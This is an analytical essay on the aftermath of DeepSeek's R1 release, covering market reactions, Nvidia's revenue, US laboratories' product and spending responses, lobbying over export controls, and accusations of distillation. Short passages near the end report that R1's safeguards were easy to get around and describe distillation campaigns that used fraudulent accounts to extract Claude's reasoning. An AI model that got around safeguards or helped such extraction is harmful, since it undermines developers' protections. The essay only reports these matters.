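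The gain was larger for firms that were small, young or short of money, and for firms with more research to keep secret. That makes sense if investors valued R1 because companies could run it cheaply on their own machines without sending data to OpenAI. Firms that had talked only about older kinds of AI did not gain. Zhao found no effect when repeating the test on the six trading days before the release, or when substituting companies that had mentioned tariffs for those that had mentioned AI.

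For the developers and hardware makers, Zhao found an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This is a shortfall against the return the model predicted, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.2%, which is a difference between two groups of firms. The group is also very broad, as it includes Apple and Meta, whose shares rose on the 27th, and every firm in the computer and electronic equipment industries. Tiny companies count as much as Nvidia in the average. Within the group, firms that had talked about generative AI did worse than the rest.

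The −4.6% comes from a preliminary draft of July 2025. The published dissertation, Zhao's *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (2026), reports the same 1.2% gain and says developers and suppliers had negative abnormal returns. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, also found a significant negative reaction in US chip shares. New AI models don't usually have this effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that the shares most sensitive to AI tended to do better than the least sensitive ones across 29 major releases.

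### How far to trust these results

Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of R1. The returns are unadjusted, the choice of window is a judgement call, and firms making up about 40% of the S&P 500's value were due to report quarterly earnings that week. Taboga adds that the falls can't be treated as upper limits on R1's effect, because good news from elsewhere may have offset some of the damage.

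Zhao's longer window includes more unrelated news, such as Stargate's launch, Trump's AI order, Meta's spending plan and the first trading day after the threat of tariffs on Taiwanese chips. Stargate would have helped many hardware makers and the tariffs would have hurt them, so the −4.6% could be too large or too small. Earnings also moved individual shares. On 28 January, the last day of the window, Royal Caribbean rose 12% and General Motors fell nearly 9% after reporting. Averaging over hundreds of firms smooths out much of this. Zhao also got a similar result for users of AI from a window of three trading days, 24, 27 and 28 January, which leaves out Stargate.

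A more basic problem is that all the firms' returns cover the same six days. If investors favoured software and service companies that week for some other reason, hundreds of exposed firms would have risen together, and a test that treats each firm as independent evidence would overstate the certainty of the result. Zhao's comparison within industries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhao also concedes that returns alone can't rule out hype, and so looked at what the companies did next. The exposed firms were more likely to tell investors that they were using or planning to use DeepSeek or similar open models, and to include DeepSeek in code they published.

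Taboga finds losses among suppliers on the day of the panic, and Zhao finds gains among likely customers over the surrounding week. The two papers are more convincing together than separately, because a war scare or a general retreat from AI would not easily produce both results.

### Did demand for chips fall?

Some analysts thought from the start that investors were wrong to sell. On the day of the fall, analysts at the financial firm Cantor wrote that progress in AI would most likely lead to "the AI industry wanting more compute, not less", and they recommended buying Nvidia. Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $130 a share, above the closing price. Its analyst Brian Colello argued that customers already wanted more AI chips than they could get, so they would keep buying even if each model needed fewer.

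Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the eighteen months after its shares fell. The comparison starts with the quarter to October 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), because the January 2025 figures were not yet out when the shares fell. The October 2025 figure is from NVIDIA, and the April-quarter figures are from Taboga.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion |
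| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |

Data centres already supplied about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the start of this period. Its other businesses brought in only about $4 billion a quarter, so they are unlikely to explain much of the growth. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips, but customers who needed far fewer chips would have been unlikely to pay more for them.

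Use of AI models grew even faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many competing models. Taboga estimates from OpenRouter's data that total use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in a week of July 2026, about 109 times as much. Use of closed models from the four leading US laboratories rose nearly fortyfold, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, and it was gaining customers, so use grew faster there than across AI as a whole. A token from a small model also takes much less computing than one from a large model.

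Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Similarly, total chip use rises only if the number of AI tasks grows faster than the computing per task shrinks. Suppose a new method cuts the computing and the price per task to a tenth. Total chip use falls to 30% of what it was if people run three times as many tasks, and triples if they run 30 times as many. The break-even point is ten times as many tasks, and economic theory doesn't guarantee that use will grow by more than that.

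The revenue figures count heavily against the fear that chip demand would soon drop. They are weaker evidence for the Jevons argument, which requires that lower costs *caused* the extra demand. Models also became more capable over the same period, and people might have used them more even at the old prices. Reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task, so R1, though cheap for a reasoning model, was of a type that increases the need for computing. The shortage Colello described is another explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still described the chips at cloud companies as "sold out" in late 2025, and with customers waiting, Nvidia could have lost some of them without selling less.

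Investors took time to settle on the optimistic view. When NBC Bay Area (2025) reported that Nvidia was down more than 12% for the year, it listed efficient AI models among investors' concerns, along with export controls, tariffs and slower growth. By then the share price reflected both commercial and government risks, whereas the fall on 27 January, which also hit power companies, had mostly reflected commercial ones.

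## What US laboratories and cloud companies changed

Investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January 2025 were guessing what its customers would do next. Within days, the biggest of those customers and the laboratories that rent computers from them started to show their plans. They improved their products, kept their spending plans, and in two cases began offering R1 themselves. But technology companies routinely change products and set budgets, and they had already planned some of what journalists called a response to DeepSeek.

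### OpenAI's o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and fairly cheap reasoning model, on 31 January, four days after the share-price fall. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, which researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London wrote within days, describes the release as a response to DeepSeek. The dates make that unlikely. Most of them come from BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*

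| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3-mini and says it could be out by the end of January |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman thanks outside safety testers, says the model is final and promises it in about "a couple of weeks" |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman says free users will get o3-mini too |
| 26 January | Altman promises subscribers to the Plus plan 100 queries a day |
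| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, with 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers |

OpenAI had finished o3-mini and set a release window before R1 came out, and it kept to that window, so R1 moved the date by a few days at most. On the evening of the share-price fall, Altman wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases" (NDTV, 2025), meaning bring them forward, but he did not say which ones. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, is more likely to have been one of them than o3-mini, because it came out on 2 February without a publicly announced date, but this is a guess.

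Three days after DeepSeek began giving away a reasoning model, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get one for the first time. R1 could have caused that decision, but the share-price fall could not, because it came four days after the announcement. Only the subscribers' allowance improved over the weekend of the panic, from 100 queries a day to 150. That is a small change, and OpenAI may simply have found more computing capacity.

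TestingCatalog lists o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 93% less than o1. This looks like the most dramatic concession, but it compares a small model with a large one, and OpenAI had already promised a cheap model in December. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at its medium setting, so customers with that kind of work did get a large discount. A developer generating 100 million output tokens would have paid $6,000 for o1, $440 for o3-mini and $219 for R1.

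OpenAI may have been trying to match DeepSeek's price, but it still charged about twice as much for both input and output. OpenAI says it had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4, so a large drop was normal for the company. R1 may have pushed the price lower than OpenAI had planned, but showing that would require evidence of the price it had settled on before 20 January. The Turing Institute researchers add that OpenAI had "cut their prices twice in recent days", but they don't name the products or the amounts.

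### Showing the reasoning

R1's clearest effect on any American laboratory was that OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, while R1 displayed its own. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January, a user asked whether OpenAI would ever release this text. Sam Altman replied that a more detailed version was coming soon, and added "credit to r1 for updating us" (Sherrer, 2025). OpenAI made the change to o3-mini within a week. Users still didn't get the raw reasoning, but the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the new version "a big step closer" in a post (quoted in Mezha.Media, 2025).

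This is about as strong as public evidence gets that R1 caused the change. The change came after R1, and the chief executive gave the reason for it beforehand. That reason was also mildly embarrassing, since companies don't usually credit a rival for their product decisions.

Taboga explains that laboratories withhold or summarise a model's intermediate steps because these are the most useful thing a competitor could copy. OpenAI had said two days earlier that DeepSeek might have trained on its models' outputs. If worry about copying had been OpenAI's main motive, it would have shown less of its models' reasoning, but it showed more. That worry may still explain why it withheld the raw text.

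Google had less to change here because its experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model had shown its reasoning since December 2024, before R1's release. R1 led many more people to expect this from models.

### Meta's "war rooms"

On Sunday 26 January The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. According to *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), two teams were to work out how DeepSeek had trained and run its model so cheaply. A third was looking into the training data, and the fourth into whether Meta should restructure its Llama models to resemble DeepSeek's. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might beat even the next version of Llama.

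The story relies on anonymous employees. Meta neither confirmed nor denied that the teams existed, and said it regularly evaluated all competing models. But three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more or less confirmed their purpose. He told investors in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things", that Meta was still digesting them, and that it hoped to build some of them into its own systems. He said this was how the industry worked "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not".

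The link to DeepSeek is therefore strong, even if the number of rooms is uncertain. Share prices did not prompt Meta's response, because the report came out before the markets opened and Meta's shares then rose. No one in the account mentioned the government either. Engineers saw a rival's product that was cheaper than theirs and possibly better, and tried to find out how it worked.

### Open weights

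Altman's best-known remark about R1 addressed the model only indirectly. In the same Reddit session, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman said the company was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". He also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority, but people tend to leave this out. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, added that there were no final decisions. Sherrer thinks DeepSeek's success was the likely motive. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that when asked separately whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman said OpenAI would make better models but would have a smaller lead than in previous years.

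OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models on 5 August 2025, more than six months after the R1 shock. Taboga describes them as very fast reasoning models that need little hardware and can run on consumer graphics chips. That month Altman told CNBC that competition from Chinese open models was one factor in the decision, because much of the world would have built on those models if OpenAI hadn't released its own. This is good evidence that Chinese competition mattered, but weaker evidence about R1 in particular, since Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had also released strong open-weight models by then. R1 probably started or sped up the debate inside OpenAI about releasing open weights, and the later models would have made that debate harder to drop.

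Altman's explanation is also hard to attribute to market or national-security pressure alone, because it fits both. When developers build on a Chinese model, OpenAI loses customers and, in the view of officials in Washington, the United States loses influence.

Zuckerberg made the national argument more openly. He told investors there was going to be a global open-source standard and that "for our kind of national advantage, it's important that it's an American standard". But most of his answer was about costs. He compared giving Llama away to Meta's earlier decision to share its designs for data-centre hardware. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers standardised on them, and prices fell for everyone, including Meta. He expected chipmakers and developers to tune their products for Llama in the same way. He said DeepSeek had "only strengthened our conviction", so by his own account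 R1 gave Meta another argument for its existing policy of giving Llama away.

Taboga also counts Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models among the American releases that followed R1, but both model families began before it. Google released the first Gemma in February 2024 and Nvidia published Nemotron models that year too, so R1 can only have affected later versions.

Taboga's explanation for the releases doesn't depend on R1. When free software spread in the 1990s, established companies first saw it as a threat and later found ways to profit from it. Microsoft, for example, was hostile to the free operating system Linux but later supported it on its own cloud. A company that controls something customers still have to pay for, such as computing or distribution, gains when the products used with it get cheaper. Nvidia is the clearest example, because anyone who downloads one of its Nemotron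 models needs chips to run it.

### Spending plans

Investors who sold on 27 January feared that the big technology companies would cut their capital expenditure. Four of those companies gave spending figures within about a month of each other.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Guidance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft | About $80 billion on AI in the year to June 2025 | Before R1 |
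| 24 January | Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | After R1, before the share-price fall |
| 29 January | Meta | $60–65 billion, unchanged | After the fall |
| 29 January | Microsoft | Two more quarters at about the level of the last one, $22.6 billion | After the fall |
| 4 February | Alphabet | About $75 billion in 2025 | After the fall |
| 6 February | Amazon | About $100 billion in 2025 | After the fall |

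Microsoft's January figure comes from Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’* (2025). It isn't directly comparable with the others because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and its quarterly figure includes spending on things other than AI. Meta spent $39 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), so its plan meant an increase of 54% to 67%.

The first test of whether R1 would reduce spending came on 29 January, when Meta and Microsoft reported results and analysts asked both about DeepSeek. Neither company cut its spending plans. At its current rate, Microsoft would spend about $68 billion over three quarters, which left it on course for the plan it had announced before R1.

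Before turning to the results on Microsoft's earnings call, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that each generation of hardware typically doubled the computing a customer got for the money when running a model, and that better software brought a more than tenfold gain with each generation of models (Microsoft, 2025). On that view, R1 was a large step along a path Microsoft already expected. Nadella credited DeepSeek with "some real innovations" but thought lower prices would lead people to use more AI. He compared this to companies' move from their own servers to the cloud, when "More people bought servers, except it was called cloud."

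Mark Zuckerberg said it was probably too early to have a strong opinion on what DeepSeek meant for spending. He still expected infrastructure to be a major advantage, but said Meta might learn it was wrong.

One reason was that reasoning models can give better answers when they do more computing on each question, so a company that can afford more chips can use them to improve answers even after training ends. The other was the number of people Meta serves. A company pays to train a model once, but pays to run it every time somebody asks a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $100 million to train and $1.2 billion a year to run for a billion users. Cutting the training cost by 90% would save $90 million, or about 7% of the first year's total. R1 was also cheap to run, which would save much more, but Zuckerberg expected companies like Meta to spend at least some of that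 saving on better answers.

Two other facts from the calls help explain why the fear of a cut was misplaced. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that most of the 2025 spending would go to the core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A cheaper way to train a chatbot has limited bearing on that business. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had almost $300 billion of signed contracts still to deliver and wouldn't have enough AI capacity to meet demand until about the middle of the year. She had told investors in October, before the DeepSeek shock, to expect the shortage.

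These explanations deserve some suspicion, because both executives had an interest in demand for computing. Microsoft rents out computers, so its chief executive was unlikely to tell investors that the world needed fewer of them. Altman had launched Stargate a week before he responded to R1 by saying that "more compute is more important now than ever before", as Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reports. The spending is better evidence than the explanations, because it was a lot of money to spend just to keep up appearances.

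Shareholders weren't rewarding this spending either. Microsoft's shares fell 4.2% the next morning, and *Microsoft's AI grew 157% year over year* (Bakst, 2025) links the fall to investors' closer attention to AI spending after DeepSeek. Microsoft also said on the call that growth in its cloud business had come in at the bottom of its forecast range because of weak sales outside AI, which may be another reason for the fall. If share prices had been driving these budgets, Microsoft would have had good reason to trim its plans.

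Microsoft said that its capital expenditure would grow more slowly in the following financial year. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, explained that the company had been catching up on land and buildings and would now shift spending towards the servers that go inside them. This did not suggest a retreat, and it was unlikely to hurt Nvidia, which sells chips for those servers.

Alphabet and Amazon gave their spending figures after the panic, but with their regular results at the usual time of year. I know of no statement or document supporting the idea that R1 frightened them into spending more, though the timing is consistent with it. The safest conclusion is that R1 didn't reduce anybody's budget and hasn't been shown to have raised one. A year later, Meta's Zuckerberg again told investors that building AI infrastructure efficiently would become a strategic advantage, according to Fortune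 (2026).

### Selling access to R1

Microsoft added R1 to its model catalogue for cloud customers on 29 January, two days after the share-price fall, and Amazon offered it within days. Microsoft also said that the smaller distilled versions would soon run directly on some Windows laptops. Hosting R1 depended on its release, so the only open question here is why the companies chose to host it.

Microsoft distributed R1 even though it was OpenAI's main backer and OpenAI was suggesting that same day that DeepSeek had improperly copied its models. Security concerns alone would not explain this decision. Microsoft earns money from running whichever model a customer picks, and its catalogue already held thousands of them. When an analyst asked whether it mattered to Microsoft if customers used open or proprietary models, Nadella answered that most applications end up using several.

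Security still affected how Microsoft sold R1. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek keeps users' information on servers in China, which was a large part of the case against the app. Someone who uses a copy of R1 in an American data centre doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. An organisation could therefore ban the app and still use the model, so the US Navy's ban is consistent with R1's place in Microsoft's catalogue.

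Worries about DeepSeek may even have brought the cloud companies business. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which they don't get by downloading the model. Microsoft could offer a contract, and it said it had tested R1 with automated attacks and security scans and connected it to its content filters. Those steps address a real weakness, as the Turing Institute researchers noted early concerns about how easily users could get around R1's safeguards. But they don't establish whether the model has subtler faults from its training.

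### Safety testing and commitments

The evidence that R1 made laboratories less careful is much weaker than the theory, though there is good reason to expect that effect. In the race models described earlier, developers who are behind or nearly level take more risks, and Altman had said publicly that OpenAI's lead was shrinking.

o3-mini is poor evidence for it. Outside researchers had tested the model before R1 came out, and OpenAI says it used the same approach to safety testing as for o1. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, the safety report by OpenAI (2025), carries the same date as the release. OpenAI was also willing to publish an unwelcome result. *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to get a "medium" rating for the risk of autonomous misuse, because it had become better at coding.

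OpenAI's release of deep research two days later looks more hurried. The company published the tool's safety report on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first paying customers got access. The delay is consistent with a rushed launch, but OpenAI may have finished the tests before the launch and been slow to write them up. The Turing Institute researchers mention speculation at the time that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but thought it too early to tell.

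The most worrying evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers days to assess new models, rather than the months they once had. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. If they were right, commercial competition was weakening safety testing. But OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and the report did not single out DeepSeek. R1 probably added to the pressure, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

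OpenAI also changed its written commitments that month. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

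I think the link between DeepSeek and this clause is weak, even though R1 was a powerful model from a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had put a similar provision in its own safety policy in October 2024, three months before R1, so the idea was already in circulation. The clause also applies only to high-risk systems, and R1 was about as capable as o1, which OpenAI had rated as a medium risk and released.

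## How companies took the shock to Washington

American AI companies and investors were explaining R1 to the government while the companies' engineers studied it. Most of them described DeepSeek, a commercial rival, as a national-security problem and asked for measures that would have helped their own businesses. Nvidia also made a security argument, but used it to support selling more chips to China.

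### The Sputnik comparison

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* describes how other technology leaders and politicians soon adopted the comparison. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, used it to argue that Congress should invest in AI.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and many Americans feared their country had fallen behind. President Eisenhower warned in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and security. That year the Defense Department set up the research agency now called DARPA, Congress funded more science teaching, and the government founded NASA. Comparing R1 to Sputnik is therefore partly a request for public money, some of which could go to companies like those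 Andreessen invests in.

The comparison has some merit, because a foreign rival had done something that many Americans thought only their own companies could do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought R1 was technically unremarkable. But in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week share prices fell, he wrote that it was geopolitically significant because a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in costs. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan writes that three other Chinese laboratories announced models just before the Lunar New Year that they said could match o1. He suspects that the Chinese government coordinated the releases but gives no evidence, and the timing could also be explained by competing companies hurrying to publish before a long holiday.

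Atalan still concludes that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet". Soviet engineers built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek trained its models on American chips and let American companies download them. Launching the first satellite was also a single feat, while AI developers keep building on one another's work.

Huw Roberts raises similar objections in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He reserves the term "Sputnik moment" for China surpassing American capabilities, and he expected Western companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods and run them on more chips. He thinks a real Sputnik moment could come from Chinese research into other kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired systems. It could also come slowly, if Chinese companies deploy cheap models across the economy while American companies concentrate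 on building more powerful ones.

These are good objections to the comparison as a description of the technology, but they matter less for its political effect, because politicians can act on an alarm that turns out to be exaggerated.

The Diplomat argues that technology executives have a clear financial interest in talk of an arms race. Its best example is Scale AI, which had nearly $250 million in Defense Department contracts and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement appeared on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so Scale must have planned it earlier. One of Scale's managing directors, Michael Kratsios, became Trump's science adviser and later made some of the government's accusations against Chinese laboratories. The Diplomat also counts Stargate's $500 billion as a reward for this kind of talk, which is less convincing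 because the money was private.

### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Amodei's essay is the most detailed argument that R1 strengthened the case for chip export controls. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before V3, so an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he thought should halve the expected cost, to about an eighth of Sonnet's.

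If "a few" means three or four, Sonnet cost five to seven times as much as V3, which would put V3 on the existing trend or slightly behind it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost and the fourfold rate is his own guess.

Amodei then argued that companies spend these savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China, but that purchases worth $10 billion would be hard to hide. Export controls could therefore determine whether China had such AI at the same time as the US. If it did, he feared it would put more of its talent and money into military uses. He concluded that R1 had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week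 ago", and that the US should also ban sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip that was still legal to export to China.

The argument depends on chips remaining the main obstacle. Spies who stole a finished model would not need millions of chips to train it, although they would need many to run it widely. It is also hard to say what result from DeepSeek would have counted against the controls. If R1 had been poor, a supporter could have said that the controls were working, and when it turned out to be good, Amodei said that they needed strengthening. He does offer one partial test, which is that if the controls had failed completely, he would have expected DeepSeek to own only H100s, Nvidia's banned flagship chip. Analysts had instead reported a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s.

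Anthropic had a commercial interest in this policy. It competes with DeepSeek, doesn't sell chips, and doesn't offer Claude in China, so tighter controls would slow a rival without Anthropic losing any Chinese customers. Amodei also used the essay to point out that Sonnet was still much better than V3 at coding.

However, Amodei held this position before R1. A few weeks earlier, he had argued for stronger controls in a newspaper article with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. V3 could still have influenced him, since he says Anthropic noticed it when it came out in December.

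### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI submitted its proposals for the White House's AI action plan in March 2025. In the submission, Lehane (2025) wrote that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" and that it mattered as a gauge of the competition with China. Like Amodei, he presented R1 as technically ordinary but politically alarming.

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". He compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the US had restricted, and warned that the Communist Party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. He noted that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data.

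This evidence does not fully support Lehane's wording. Any company in China has to obey Chinese law, so the legal point shows that the state could compel DeepSeek to act, not that it runs the company. Lehane gave no evidence of a subsidy, and DeepSeek's known funding came from Liang's hedge fund. He better supported his claim that DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud, because he linked to outside testing. But he attributed this to the Party's attitude to American intellectual property, when less safety training would be a simpler explanation.

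The submission listed possible security rules for data centres in "Tier I", the most trusted group of countries under the diffusion rule. Lehane suggested that one of these rules could prohibit Chinese equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". Journalists reported this as a call for a broader ban. SiliconANGLE (2025), for example, wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, points out that OpenAI may have meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. The privacy argument applies only to the online service.

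Lehane also used DeepSeek to support requests that had little to do with it. On copyright, he cited DeepSeek's progress and argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over this kind of training, including the New York Times, which had sued in December 2023. Lehane also wanted the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws, and counted 781 AI bills already proposed in the states that year. Other requests included tax credits for data centres and faster security clearances for AI laboratories.

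His export-control proposals were openly commercial. He asked the government to consider the "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for all the customers a product could have. OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on China but admit more countries to Tier I and remove the limits on how much computing power they could buy. That would have kept its main Chinese rivals restricted and made it easier for OpenAI to sell almost everywhere else.

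Most of this agenda probably didn't come from R1. OpenAI (2025) presented its recommendations as building on an earlier policy paper, and Altman had been writing about "democratic" AI since 2024. The proposed restriction on Chinese models is the part R1 is most likely to have caused, since Lehane had just described DeepSeek as a threat.

### Nvidia's case against controls

Nvidia wanted almost the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. When the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, a week before R1, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, published a statement arguing that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and weaken America's global competitiveness. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia got 17% of its revenue from China and had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule, as had Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia also treated DeepSeek as a customer entitled to standard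 technical support, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026).

On the day its shares fell, Nvidia said DeepSeek had used "fully export control compliant" computing power. It added that serving DeepSeek's users would require more Nvidia chips, as The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025) reports. Nvidia was answering both investors who feared lower demand and officials who suspected smuggling.

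Nvidia's broader argument is that controls encourage China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang was already making this argument in May 2023, when he told the Financial Times that if China couldn't buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Two years later he called the controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. He also said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's presidency (AFP, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025).

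Huang also made a security argument. On an earnings call covered by KrASIA, he said that whoever led China's AI market was "positioned to lead globally", so the US should want Chinese developers to depend on American chips. He valued that market at $50 billion and said the controls had effectively closed it to American companies. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Nvidia had just written down $5.5 billion of inventory because of a new licence requirement.

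The fall in market share is weak evidence for Huang's argument. The controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so its share could have dropped even if the local alternatives were poor. To show that the controls backfired, Huang would need evidence that China has, or soon will have, more computing power than it would have had without them.

Amodei thought this unlikely in the near future, because Huawei's best AI chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and China might not be able to make enough of them. Nvidia's statement on the day of the fall supports his view, since DeepSeek would not have needed more Nvidia chips if Chinese ones had been good substitutes. But Huang's argument is mostly about the long run, and controls could hold China back for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry.

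### The distillation accusations

OpenAI was cautious at first in accusing DeepSeek of copying its models. On 29 January 2025 a spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would work closely with the US government to protect its technology. David Sacks, Trump's adviser for AI and crypto, called theft "possible" but offered no further evidence, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). However, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Sacks as saying that OpenAI had evidence. OpenAI published no proof, but Data Center Dynamics relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked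 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek could not have copied R1's reasoning directly from o1, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. It could have trained on o1's final answers, or on the outputs of OpenAI's other models. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that V3's web data contained OpenAI answers, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it also collected answers on purpose.

Over the next twenty months, the accusations spread to more companies and then to the US government.

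| Date | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | May have distilled OpenAI's models |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Still distilling, with methods designed to avoid detection |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| April 2026 | Kratsios | Foreign actors, including China | Industrial-scale distillation |
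| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | The largest known distillation campaign against Claude |
| July 2026 | Kratsios | Moonshot AI | Large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, FBI and the US cybersecurity agency | Six Chinese companies | Targeting American models since at least late 2024 |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot AI | Wide-scale distillation |

OpenAI raised the issue privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In its February 2026 memo to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

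Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which had started the panic, therefore accounted for less than 1% of the total. Even so, 150,000 well-chosen answers could be useful, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 samples. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning.

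Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, and had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific, but Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. Admitting that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got past its defences was embarrassing, which makes the claim somewhat more believable. However, Anthropic also advertises its model by saying that rivals are eager to copy it.

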